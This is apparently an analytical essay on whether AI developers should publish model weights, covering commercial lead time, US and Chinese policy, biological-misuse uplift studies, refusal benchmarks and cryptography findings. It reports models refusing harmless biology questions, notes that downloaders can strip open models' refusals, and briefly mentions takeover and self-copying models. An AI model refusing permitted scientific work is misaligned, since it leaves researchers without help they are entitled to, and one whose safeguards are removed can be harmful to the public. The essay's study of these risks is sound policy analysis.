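Closed weights can pay off if a company keeps renewing its lead, even when a single lead is too short. Suppose the $10 million company releases a better model every four months, just as rivals match the previous one. Each model earns only $39 million in extra profit, less than half of the $80 million that openness is worth. But if openness would bring in that $80 million only once, the company can compare it with the combined profit from several models. Two models earn $77 million, and a third takes the total past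 $80 million.

Openness might bring a one-off gain if most of its value is reputation, since a company needs to become known to developers and researchers only once. But if every published model would bring in another $80 million, the company loses $41 million on each one it withholds, and keeping a rolling lead repeats that loss. The cost of training the new models makes no difference if the company would have trained them anyway, but any extra spending to stay ahead comes out of the $39 million.

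### What manufacturers relied on

In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers rated ways of protecting a new product or manufacturing process from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). They answered for their industry as a whole, so they didn't have to reveal their own company's policies.

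| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or service efforts | 5.59 | 4.55 |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Learning to produce more cheaply before rivals do | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |

Lead time scored well above patents for both products and processes. Secrecy protected processes better than products, probably because a company can hide what happens in its factory but wants customers to see its products. The main exception was the drug industry, where managers gave product patents 6.5. Of the 18 industries with at least ten replies, it was the only one where most managers rated patents above every other method.

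Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, reported a larger survey from 1994, with replies from 1,478 of the 3,240 industrial laboratories sampled. The laboratories estimated the percentage of their recent innovations that each method had effectively protected. They rated secrecy and lead time as each effective for just over half of product innovations, and patents came last.

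Secrecy had become much more important since the first survey. Cohen and colleagues could compare 33 industries. In 1983, secrecy was not among the top two methods for protecting products in any of them, but by 1994 it was among the top two in 24. The researchers did not know why. They also found that industries that relied on lead time tended to rely on sales, service and manufacturing too, which supports Teece's argument about complementary assets.

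These surveys make Isomorphic's approach look sensible, because the company can protect each asset in the way that works best for it. Customers never see IsoDDE, so Isomorphic can keep it secret like a manufacturing process, and it can patent the drugs IsoDDE finds.

The surveys give less support for closed weights when a company's lead lasts four months. Levin and colleagues also asked how long a capable rival would take to copy an innovation. For a major unpatented product, the median answer was one to three years in 89 of 129 lines of business and less than a year in 25. For an ordinary unpatented product, it was less than a year in 85 lines. Managers who praised lead time probably had longer leads in mind than most AI developers get. Neither survey measured how much profit a lead brought in.

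### Isomorphic keeps its engine

In May 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $2.1 billion funding round, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The company works on its own drugs and on joint projects with Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson. It plans to spend the money on developing IsoDDE, hiring staff and moving its drugs towards clinical trials.

Exclusivity can be worth a lot to such a company even if it lasts only a few months. Suppose having IsoDDE to itself gives Isomorphic an extra 2% chance each month of being first to patent a molecule worth $1 billion. (Both numbers are invented.) Exclusivity is then worth $20 million a month, and if *B* is $80 million, it pays for itself after about four months. By November, IsoDDE's lead on affinity had already lasted nine months.

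Isomorphic also has less to gain from openness than most developers do. It doesn't need other programmers to build products on IsoDDE, and its connection with AlphaFold probably attracts researchers anyway. Still, the $2.1 billion shows only what investors expect. The announcement doesn't name a drug on the market or say what the partners pay, so it is too early to tell whether the strategy has worked.

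### Moonshot publishes and Alibaba closes

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later models, according to the technology blog Interconnected. Kimi K3, by contrast, was in heavy demand before Moonshot published its weights. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that within about two days of the model's launch in July 2026, requests had nearly reached the limit of Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers. It published the weights eight days later.

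Exclusivity is worth little to a company that can't serve the customers it attracts. Moonshot was in much the same position as the hypothetical company that gains $2 million a month and would need more than four years to break even. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) that publishing weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built.

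Moonshot found a way to charge for some of that capacity. K3's licence lets companies use the model internally for free, but a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if its group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts of an open model usually compete on price, so the licence may already have kept prices up.

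Moonshot then asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage in late August. If the hosts charged Moonshot's prices, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $4.50 per million output tokens, and it wouldn't have to buy the computers. If large hosts accept such terms, a developer can publish its weights and still keep part of the profit it would have made from a closed model.

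Alibaba has moved toward closed weights. When it released Qwen3.8-Max in August, it promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, 2026). Within days, TechNode described a plan to charge large commercial users of Alibaba's next open model a share of their revenue (*Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model*, 2026). But in November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights and said only that smaller versions of the series would be available soon (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026).

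Alibaba owns China's leading cloud business, so it depends less than Moonshot on other companies to host its models and gains more by bringing customers to its own servers. But closing the weights has not let it raise prices. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) lists a price of $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, 25% less than Qwen3.8-Max cost overseas at its launch.

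Competition from open models may be one reason. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through a computer's command line, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Customers can already download a better model for that kind of work, so Alibaba can't charge them for exclusivity.

### The national case for closed weights

A government may want weights to stay closed even when the developer would earn more by publishing them. If an American company publishes a model that is unusually good at designing drugs or verifying chips, Chinese laboratories can download it the same day without having paid for any of the research. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Producing a model's weights takes months of computation on such chips, so publishing them gives Chinese users some of what the restrictions are meant to deny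 them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right points.

This argument is most convincing for a model that Chinese developers could not easily build themselves, such as one trained on an American drug company's private data. It is weaker for a general language model, because Chinese developers can train their own and are only a few months behind.

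In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American companies warned in an open letter that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models could drive more users to Chinese AI (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Several of these companies use or sell open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. But Chinese developers do already make most of the popular open-weight models.

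An allied government that can't download the best American model may let its hospitals and universities build on a Chinese one, and switching later could be expensive. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert expected governments to want open models more as AI becomes more powerful, because they won't want to depend on a few companies. Similarly, restrictions on Chinese models could protect American companies at home but lose them users abroad, according to Axios.

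The Chinese company ByteDance had matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy on ligands by February 2026, so closed weights delayed Chinese access to that accuracy by at most 21 months. IsoDDE may take longer to match, because its method is secret as well as its weights.

A lead like IsoDDE's is also hard to assign to one country. The London company has American roots, and its investors include MGX of Abu Dhabi, Temasek of Singapore and the British government's fund. Its partners include American drug companies and the Swiss company Novartis. Closed weights keep IsoDDE from Chinese laboratories and from most American ones.

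Chinese developers might stop publishing their weights, in which case American restrictions would no longer push users towards them. Alibaba has closed its best model, Moonshot charges large hosts, and Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026. But Lambert thought bans could not work in practice, because training a model close to the best is cheap compared with running one for millions of users. Another government could pay for the training and publish the result.

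### Policy in Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration initially supported American open-weight models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that the government should encourage them. The plan left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights.

The debate in 2026 has mostly been about Chinese models. After Kimi K3 came out, officials considered limits on government purchases, security warnings and the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would stop Americans from dealing with listed companies without a licence. The Commerce Department had already considered listing several Chinese AI developers in 2025, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott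 Bessent also threatened sanctions over distillation.

Mozilla wrote that by September Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of 15 October, the government had not put any of the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. The House committees' recommendations in November did not include a general ban either.

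The US government has been more lenient with American open-weight models than with closed ones. In June President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. In August the White House showed companies its plan for voluntary testing, which covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities but exempted American open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Open-weight models could still face review later if their abilities improved sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

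Moonshot's licence may make its models easier for the US government to restrict, especially as Moonshot earns more from American hosts. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argued that courts might treat a free download as an exempt transfer of information, in which case the government might have no power to stop it. But a host's contract to share revenue with Moonshot is plainly a business deal, which the government can block through sanctions or Commerce Department rules.

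These restrictions on Chinese models would stop some Americans from using them and reduce competition for American sellers. They would not protect an American scientific lead, because Chinese laboratories could still download any weights that American developers publish. To protect the lead, the government would have to restrict American publication, which its policy has encouraged since 2025.

China's President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, as Krywko reports. He has also stressed human control over AI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), the state-run People's Daily Online presented Moonshot's talks with the American cloud companies as a sign that the market disagreed with Washington.

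Beijing faces the same trade-off as Washington. Its officials are weighing the worldwide reach of Chinese models against China's economic and strategic interests, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Open weights suit China while it is slightly behind and short of chips, because they attract users whom Chinese companies could not serve themselves. If Chinese developers took the lead or got enough chips, they would have more reason to follow Alibaba and withhold the weights of their best models. Reported discussions in Beijing about limiting foreign access suggest that some officials are already thinking about this.

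### What a country must do with its lead

Closed weights can delay a rival country's access to a model, but both countries also need time to put the model to use. Suppose closed weights delay the rival by *L* months. If laboratories at home need *h* months to start using the model and the rival's laboratories need *k* months once they have an equivalent, the home country has the benefit to itself for

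*L* + *k* − *h* months.

If closed weights delay a rival country by four months, and laboratories in both countries need six months to adopt a model, the home country is four months ahead. The lead stays the same if adoption is slower, as long as it is equally slow in both countries. But secrecy can slow adoption at home, because fewer laboratories have access and nobody outside the company can adapt the model. If laboratories at home then need ten months, the advantage is 4 + 6 − 10 = 0, the same as if the developer had published the weights on the first day.

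A government that wants closed weights to help the country therefore has to get the model to its own laboratories and companies quickly, and use the lead to gain something it will keep after rivals catch up.

Software security offers the best chance of doing both in a few months. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration began deciding which organisations could use the newest American models, and set up a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software flaws. Once repaired, a flaw stays repaired even after rivals get an equally good model. Open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind at hacking, which is enough time to fix many flaws if the organisations that run the software act promptly.

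In drug discovery, the lasting gain from a lead is a patent. To get one, a country's companies have to find and test promising molecules and file their applications before rivals catch up, but they don't have to finish years of clinical trials first. A laboratory can make and test only so many molecules in four months, however good the model's suggestions are. A government that restricted a drug-design model without paying for more laboratory work could lose most of the lead while its chemists waited for results.

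A country gains less from a lead in mathematics, because anyone can use a proof once it is public. It might benefit by applying a new method first in chip design or engineering, but only if its companies had projects ready.

A lead of a few months helps least in patient care, because even a pilot as limited as Utah's for acne lasts longer than that. A country that kept its medical models closed could still have only a few approved uses when its rivals caught up.

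## Does the risk of misuse justify closed weights?

A company that publishes its weights too early loses some profit, but only until newer models replace the old one. If the model can help somebody make a biological weapon, the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision to publish. That risk also doesn't fade, because the old model stays as useful to an attacker as it was on the day of release. The company can't recall the copies, monitor their use or stop people from removing the safeguards.

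Developers that withhold weights can change a model's safeguards after release, and they do use this control. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of dangerous biology questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July 2026. Google had started blocking requests outside the model itself. If the weights had been public, Google could have released a safer version, but everyone would still have had access to the old one. Developers can also use this control to loosen safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the questions in May and 52.3% in July.

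A developer can't take back weights once it has published them, so it has a reason to wait when it is unsure whether release is safe. But somebody could always discover a new danger, so this argument alone would justify keeping every model closed forever. To justify withholding a particular model, a developer needs evidence that releasing it would make serious harm more likely.

### Two experiments with beginners

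"Uplift" is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

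The main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Together they resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with the models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five people without them (6.6%). But the models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the procedures they didn't finish. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

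So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks and had up to 13 hours for some of them.

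The paper describes the participants with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them.

Both results can be right, because answering a question about cells is easier than keeping them alive. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show good technique. Physical skill is only part of the explanation, though, because the models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials in a part of the trial that mostly involved information.

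Models probably also help beginners more when a good explanation is hard to find without AI. Growing cells is a standard technique, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it. In the computer study, models helped on every task set except a long virology problem, for which the researchers had given everyone the key paper.

Models probably had a smaller average effect in the laboratory trial than on the computer tasks, but the trial doesn't rule out a doubling. Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones are much better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. We would learn more from repeating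 the laboratory trial with 2026 models than from another written test.

### How often open and closed models refuse

BioTIER, the test that showed the change in Gemini, comes from SecureBio. It has 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Marshall and colleagues put each question to 52 models ten times. These are some of the results:

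| Model | Weights | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | closed | 67.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 series | closed | about 9–12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open | 5.6% |

No open-weight model in the test refused even half of the dangerous questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, Reflection's open-weight model released in November, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. But that figure is an average over several kinds of harm, so it isn't comparable with a BioTIER score. The Gemini 2.5 results show that closed weights don't guarantee good safeguards. Strict safeguards can also lead a model to refuse harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, and most of those it refused were close to dangerous topics.

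An open-weight model's BioTIER score applies only to the version its developer published, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. BioTIER also doesn't measure whether answers are correct or useful, so a low score shows that a model will discuss dangerous biology, not that it can help someone make a weapon.

Anyone looking for answers can use the most permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and six models together answered 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best closed safeguards "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available. Withholding a model therefore protects only the capabilities that the best open model lacks. SecureBio estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones.

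### The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. A forum essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimated that publishing models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. In most years nobody would die, but there would be a small chance of millions of deaths.

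The estimate starts from COVID-19, which by the essay's figure killed about 30 million people. If a pandemic kills *N* people and open weights raise its yearly probability by *q*, the expected number of extra deaths each year is

*N* × *q*.

The essay puts *q* at somewhat more than 0.1%, but 30 million × 0.1% is only 30,000. With pandemics the size of COVID-19, *q* would have to be about 0.33% to reach 100,000. The essay also allows for rarer, deadlier pandemics and for early attacks that inspire others, so much of the total depends on events that nobody can estimate well.

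The risk of misuse also depends on how many people would try. One commenter objected that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. Another thought the essay's estimate of 0.1% was too low, and the essay itself calls that estimate quite uncertain. The two experiments with beginners cannot settle the question because they measured ability, not intent.

The essay compares publication with a world in which no such model has open weights and closed models have good safeguards. BioTIER suggests that closed models didn't have good safeguards in 2026. If closed models also help attackers, keeping the weights closed saves fewer lives.

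At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. According to the essay, the ordinary benefits of open weights are probably smaller than that. It still advises people who worry about AI taking over from humans not to campaign against publishing models at this level. It puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and argues that open weights help outside researchers study how to prevent one. For a reader who thinks a takeover is much less likely, the case for withholding weights remains strong.

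The essay takes a stricter view of more capable models, arguing that publishing their weights would probably be harmful once they can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. A model that could greatly speed up research into new biological weapons would also be much more dangerous than one that helps amateurs make known ones.

### What one developer can prevent

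A developer can't prevent 100,000 deaths a year by keeping its own weights closed if another open model will catch up. If it delays open access by *L* months, the expected number of deaths it prevents is roughly

*N* × *q* × *L* ÷ 12.

At the essay's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, a four-month lag would save about 33,000 lives in expectation. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, the lag would still save about 330 lives, worth at least $330 million at the essay's lowest value per life. The hypothetical companies in the break-even calculation gained $80 million from openness. Society would gain more from openness than the companies do, so this comparison doesn't settle the question, but a lead too short to justify closed weights commercially may still be long enough to justify them on safety grounds.

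The misuse argument for closed weights applies only to a developer whose model would be the first of its kind with open weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds very little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. The framework reserves the most intensive testing for releases that would exceed the best closed models. It also warns that comparing models on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because people may fine-tune the model later.

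Developers can also abuse the argument that one more open model adds little risk. If each developer releases its weights because it expects a rival to do so next month, the public loses the extra time it would have had if all the developers had waited.

### Three replies to the case for withholding

The usual reply is that making a biological weapon is hard physical work, which a model can't do for anyone. The laboratory trial supports this, even though it left out some of the obstacles. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also tested each task separately, so participants never had to carry out one project from start to finish.

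But trained scientists may be a greater concern than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone with good laboratory technique might need only the kind of help that models gave in the computer study, but neither experiment tested such people.

Supporters of open weights also argue that scientists can use them to defend against biological threats. The same biology that could be misused helps scientists develop vaccines and treatments, and they may need to adapt a model to their own data. This is a good reason to give scientists access, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. A developer can approve researchers individually, though this adds delay and paperwork.

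The third reply is that many specialised biological tools are already public. Anyone can download Boltz-2 or RFdiffusion3, and *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) describes how scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses. Withholding another protein model of the same quality therefore does little to prevent misuse.

The reply is weaker for general language models. Specialised tools are hard to use without training, but a general model could help an untrained person run them and interpret the results. An attacker could gain more from such a model as more of these tools become public.

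### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Even a short lead can reduce harm if defenders use it to prepare. If preparation takes ten months, a four-month lead cuts the time attackers have to use the capability against unprepared people from ten months to six.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a case of this kind in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

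OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their cryptography findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. Neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards or said whether the flaws break them completely or only weaken them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

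Anthropic had been more open about a different finding that week. On 30 November it announced a theoretical attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards. The attack isn't practical, and Johnson reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM. Publishing the attack lets cryptographers check the mathematics before most organisations come to depend on the new standards.

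On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It advised them to list where they use the older public-key methods, deal with equipment they can't update, and upgrade the software that secures their network connections. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for these systems must support quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. The companies later confirmed in a joint statement that the government's announcement had referred to their unpublished findings.

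Replacing encryption takes far longer than open-weight developers usually need to catch up:

| Who | Target for finishing | Months from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | first half of 2027 | up to 7 |
| Google | 2029 | 25 to 37 |
| US federal government | 2030 | 37 to 49 |
| US and British cyber security authorities' goal | start of 2031 | 49 |

The last date comes from ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). If an open-weight model could find the same flaws four months from now, even OpenAI and Anthropic might not have finished by then, though they plan to protect their critical systems first. A federal agency that finished at the end of 2030 would be exposed for nearly four years.

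The lead could well last longer than four months. Open-weight models are further behind on research mathematics than on general tests, and the usual lag is measured from a closed model's release, while these models are still private. But two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third closed developer might too. The joint statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

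*NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. New encryption won't protect messages already copied, but it does protect everything sent after the change, so each month sooner that an organisation switches still helps.

Secrecy made it harder to warn people. With few details available, people speculated that AI had broken the encryption used by banks, and Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the problem as warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. Other researchers can also learn from the warning that there is something to find, although not where to look.

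Withholding the methods was still the better choice, because publishing them would have helped attackers at once, while most organisations still needed years to respond. Defenders already have replacement standards and know how to install them, so extra months are useful even if they aren't enough to complete the switch.

### What preparation would look like in biology

Biology has no replacement standard ready to install. The closest equivalent may be screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check both the sequences and the customers. According to the forum essay, much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from models that help experts develop new weapons. Screening also works before an attack, and it mainly requires changes by DNA suppliers rather than by every potential victim.

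Developers of open-weight models could also leave dangerous virology out of the training data. This might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, according to a guess in the essay, since an attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

Other defences take longer to build. A country needs ways to detect an unusual outbreak early, and enough protective equipment, hospital capacity and vaccine production to respond. Guerra argues for building such defences in layers while attackers' abilities are still limited. A fast response might also deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed.

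A four-month lead is too short to build most of these defences. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and work on the vaccines could start only because scientists knew which virus they faced. Governments can fund vaccine factories and test general methods in advance, but they can't stockpile a vaccine against a virus that nobody has made yet.

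If a developer finds a dangerous biological ability in an unreleased model, a short delay would help most if DNA suppliers and health agencies had already begun preparing. The developer could tell them privately what the model can do, as OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the cryptographic flaws. If the suppliers then needed a year to improve their screening, a four-month lead would still leave eight months in which attackers could use an equivalent open model while the old checks were in place.

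## What does withholding weights cost science, and what lies between open and closed?

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the model's code, and within the hour biologists were sending each other angry emails about DeepMind's claims. Stephanie Wankowicz, who helped write the scientists' protest letter, recalled to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that they wrote, "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them."

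Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He told the editors that publishing it without code would be a mistake, and they never showed him the revised version. According to the letter, even the reviewers did not get the code, despite repeated requests. Undark pointed out that the journal's policy requires authors to make code "promptly available to readers".

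DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 website allowed ten predictions a day at first and later twenty. Users had to choose ligands from a fixed list, so a chemist could not enter a new drug candidate, although Isomorphic was using the model for drug design. Dunbrack thought the site was adequate for a cell biologist studying one or two proteins. It was useless to people who wanted to run thousands of predictions or develop new methods. Outsiders had used AlphaFold 2's code to build easier websites, run predictions in bulk and adapt the model to particular kinds of protein, none of which DeepMind had offered directly.

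Mohammed AlQuraishi wanted to study how the model works and where it fails, but that can require retraining it, which users can't do through a website. His group had done this kind of study with OpenFold, its trainable copy of AlphaFold 2. A version trained only on proteins made of coils could still roughly predict the shape of flat sheets, which suggests that it had learned something general about folding.

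*Nature* replied that companies do much of the world's research and never submit most of it for review, so journals should work with them. AlQuraishi objected that academics still had to supply their code. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief mentioned biosecurity, but John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts and found that the benefits far outweighed the added risk.

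The journal's argument had some merit, because the paper described the method in enough detail for others to copy it. Isomorphic published far less about IsoDDE.

### What DeepMind released

DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and in November 2024 it did. It put the code online under a non-commercial licence, but scientists have to apply for the weights. The application form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, sets these terms:

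- Only universities, charities, government bodies and other non-commercial organisations may use the weights or the predictions, and not on a company's behalf.
- Nobody may use the predictions to train a similar model.
- Users may not pass the weights to anyone outside their organisation. Each file carries an identifier that links it to the person who applied.
- Google decides who gets access, at its sole discretion.

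Universities have had to adapt to these terms. At the University of Hong Kong, every user must request and download a personal copy of the weights, according to the university's computing guide, *AlphaFold 3*. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* recommends legal advice for any project that may have commercial interests, which could include a large share of drug research. AlphaFold 3 is not the only model restricted this way, since Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* also leave access to that model's weights to the company's discretion.

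### When a closed model refuses

A hosted model's filters can also block ordinary work by scientists who rely on it. Bede (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, describes a small test from September in which the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models to research how saponin, a soap-like substance, bursts human cells, and why the method works best in salty solution. Laboratories use this method to remove human DNA from a patient's sample so that they can sequence the microbes.

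Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick scored their reports between 60% and 85%. DeepSeek V4 Pro got one of the two top scores with a report that took under four minutes and cost five cents.

One prompt is weak evidence. Quick both wrote the question and graded the answers, and each model answered only once at each setting. DeepSeek's mark rose from 60% to 85% when it was set to reason for longer, so the ranking could easily change in a second run. The older Claude Opus 5 is also closed, and it answered and scored 75%. The refusal therefore came from one model's safeguards and was not an inevitable result of closed weights.

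There is better evidence that such refusals are common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused many harmless questions in the BioTIER test, and NTI's interviews suggest that safeguards often hinder legitimate biology. For now, scientists can easily work around refusals by keeping an open-weight model as a backup. That would be harder in a field where only the closed model was good enough.

### Genes that a company owned for two years

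Nobody has measured how much research closed weights prevent. The closest evidence comes from two natural experiments, in which outside events opened some scientific resources but did not affect similar ones.

The first concerns the human genome. The public Human Genome Project put its sequences online within 24 hours. Its private competitor, Celera, published a draft in 2001 and kept contractual rights over any gene the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it in non-commercial research. Nobody could redistribute it, and companies needed a licence for commercial use. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, although they knew the public project would sequence all of those genes by 2003.

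Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, followed what happened to 1,682 Celera genes and 2,851 others from the same year:

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Firmly linked to a trait or disease | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison exaggerates the harm, because the public project had targeted medically important genes first and left Celera with less important ones. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001. She also compared the same genes before and after they became public. Overall, she estimated a 20 to 30% loss of later research and products.

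Her third comparison used only Celera genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the genes' earlier publication records did not predict which were sequenced first. Scientists soon published about equally often on both groups. But fewer of the genes that stayed private for the extra year had a known link to a trait, and they had not caught up when the data ended in 2009. The pattern fits a permanent loss of one year's research from one extra year of restriction.

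Formal permission did not fully reassure academics. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Others may have stayed away because they hoped to commercialise their work later.

Science as a whole probably lost less than the study's 20 to 30%, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead. Williams also took Celera's existence as given, so the estimate leaves out any benefit of Celera's entry. The public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 after Celera began competing with it, and the earlier deadline may have helped science more than the restrictions hurt it.

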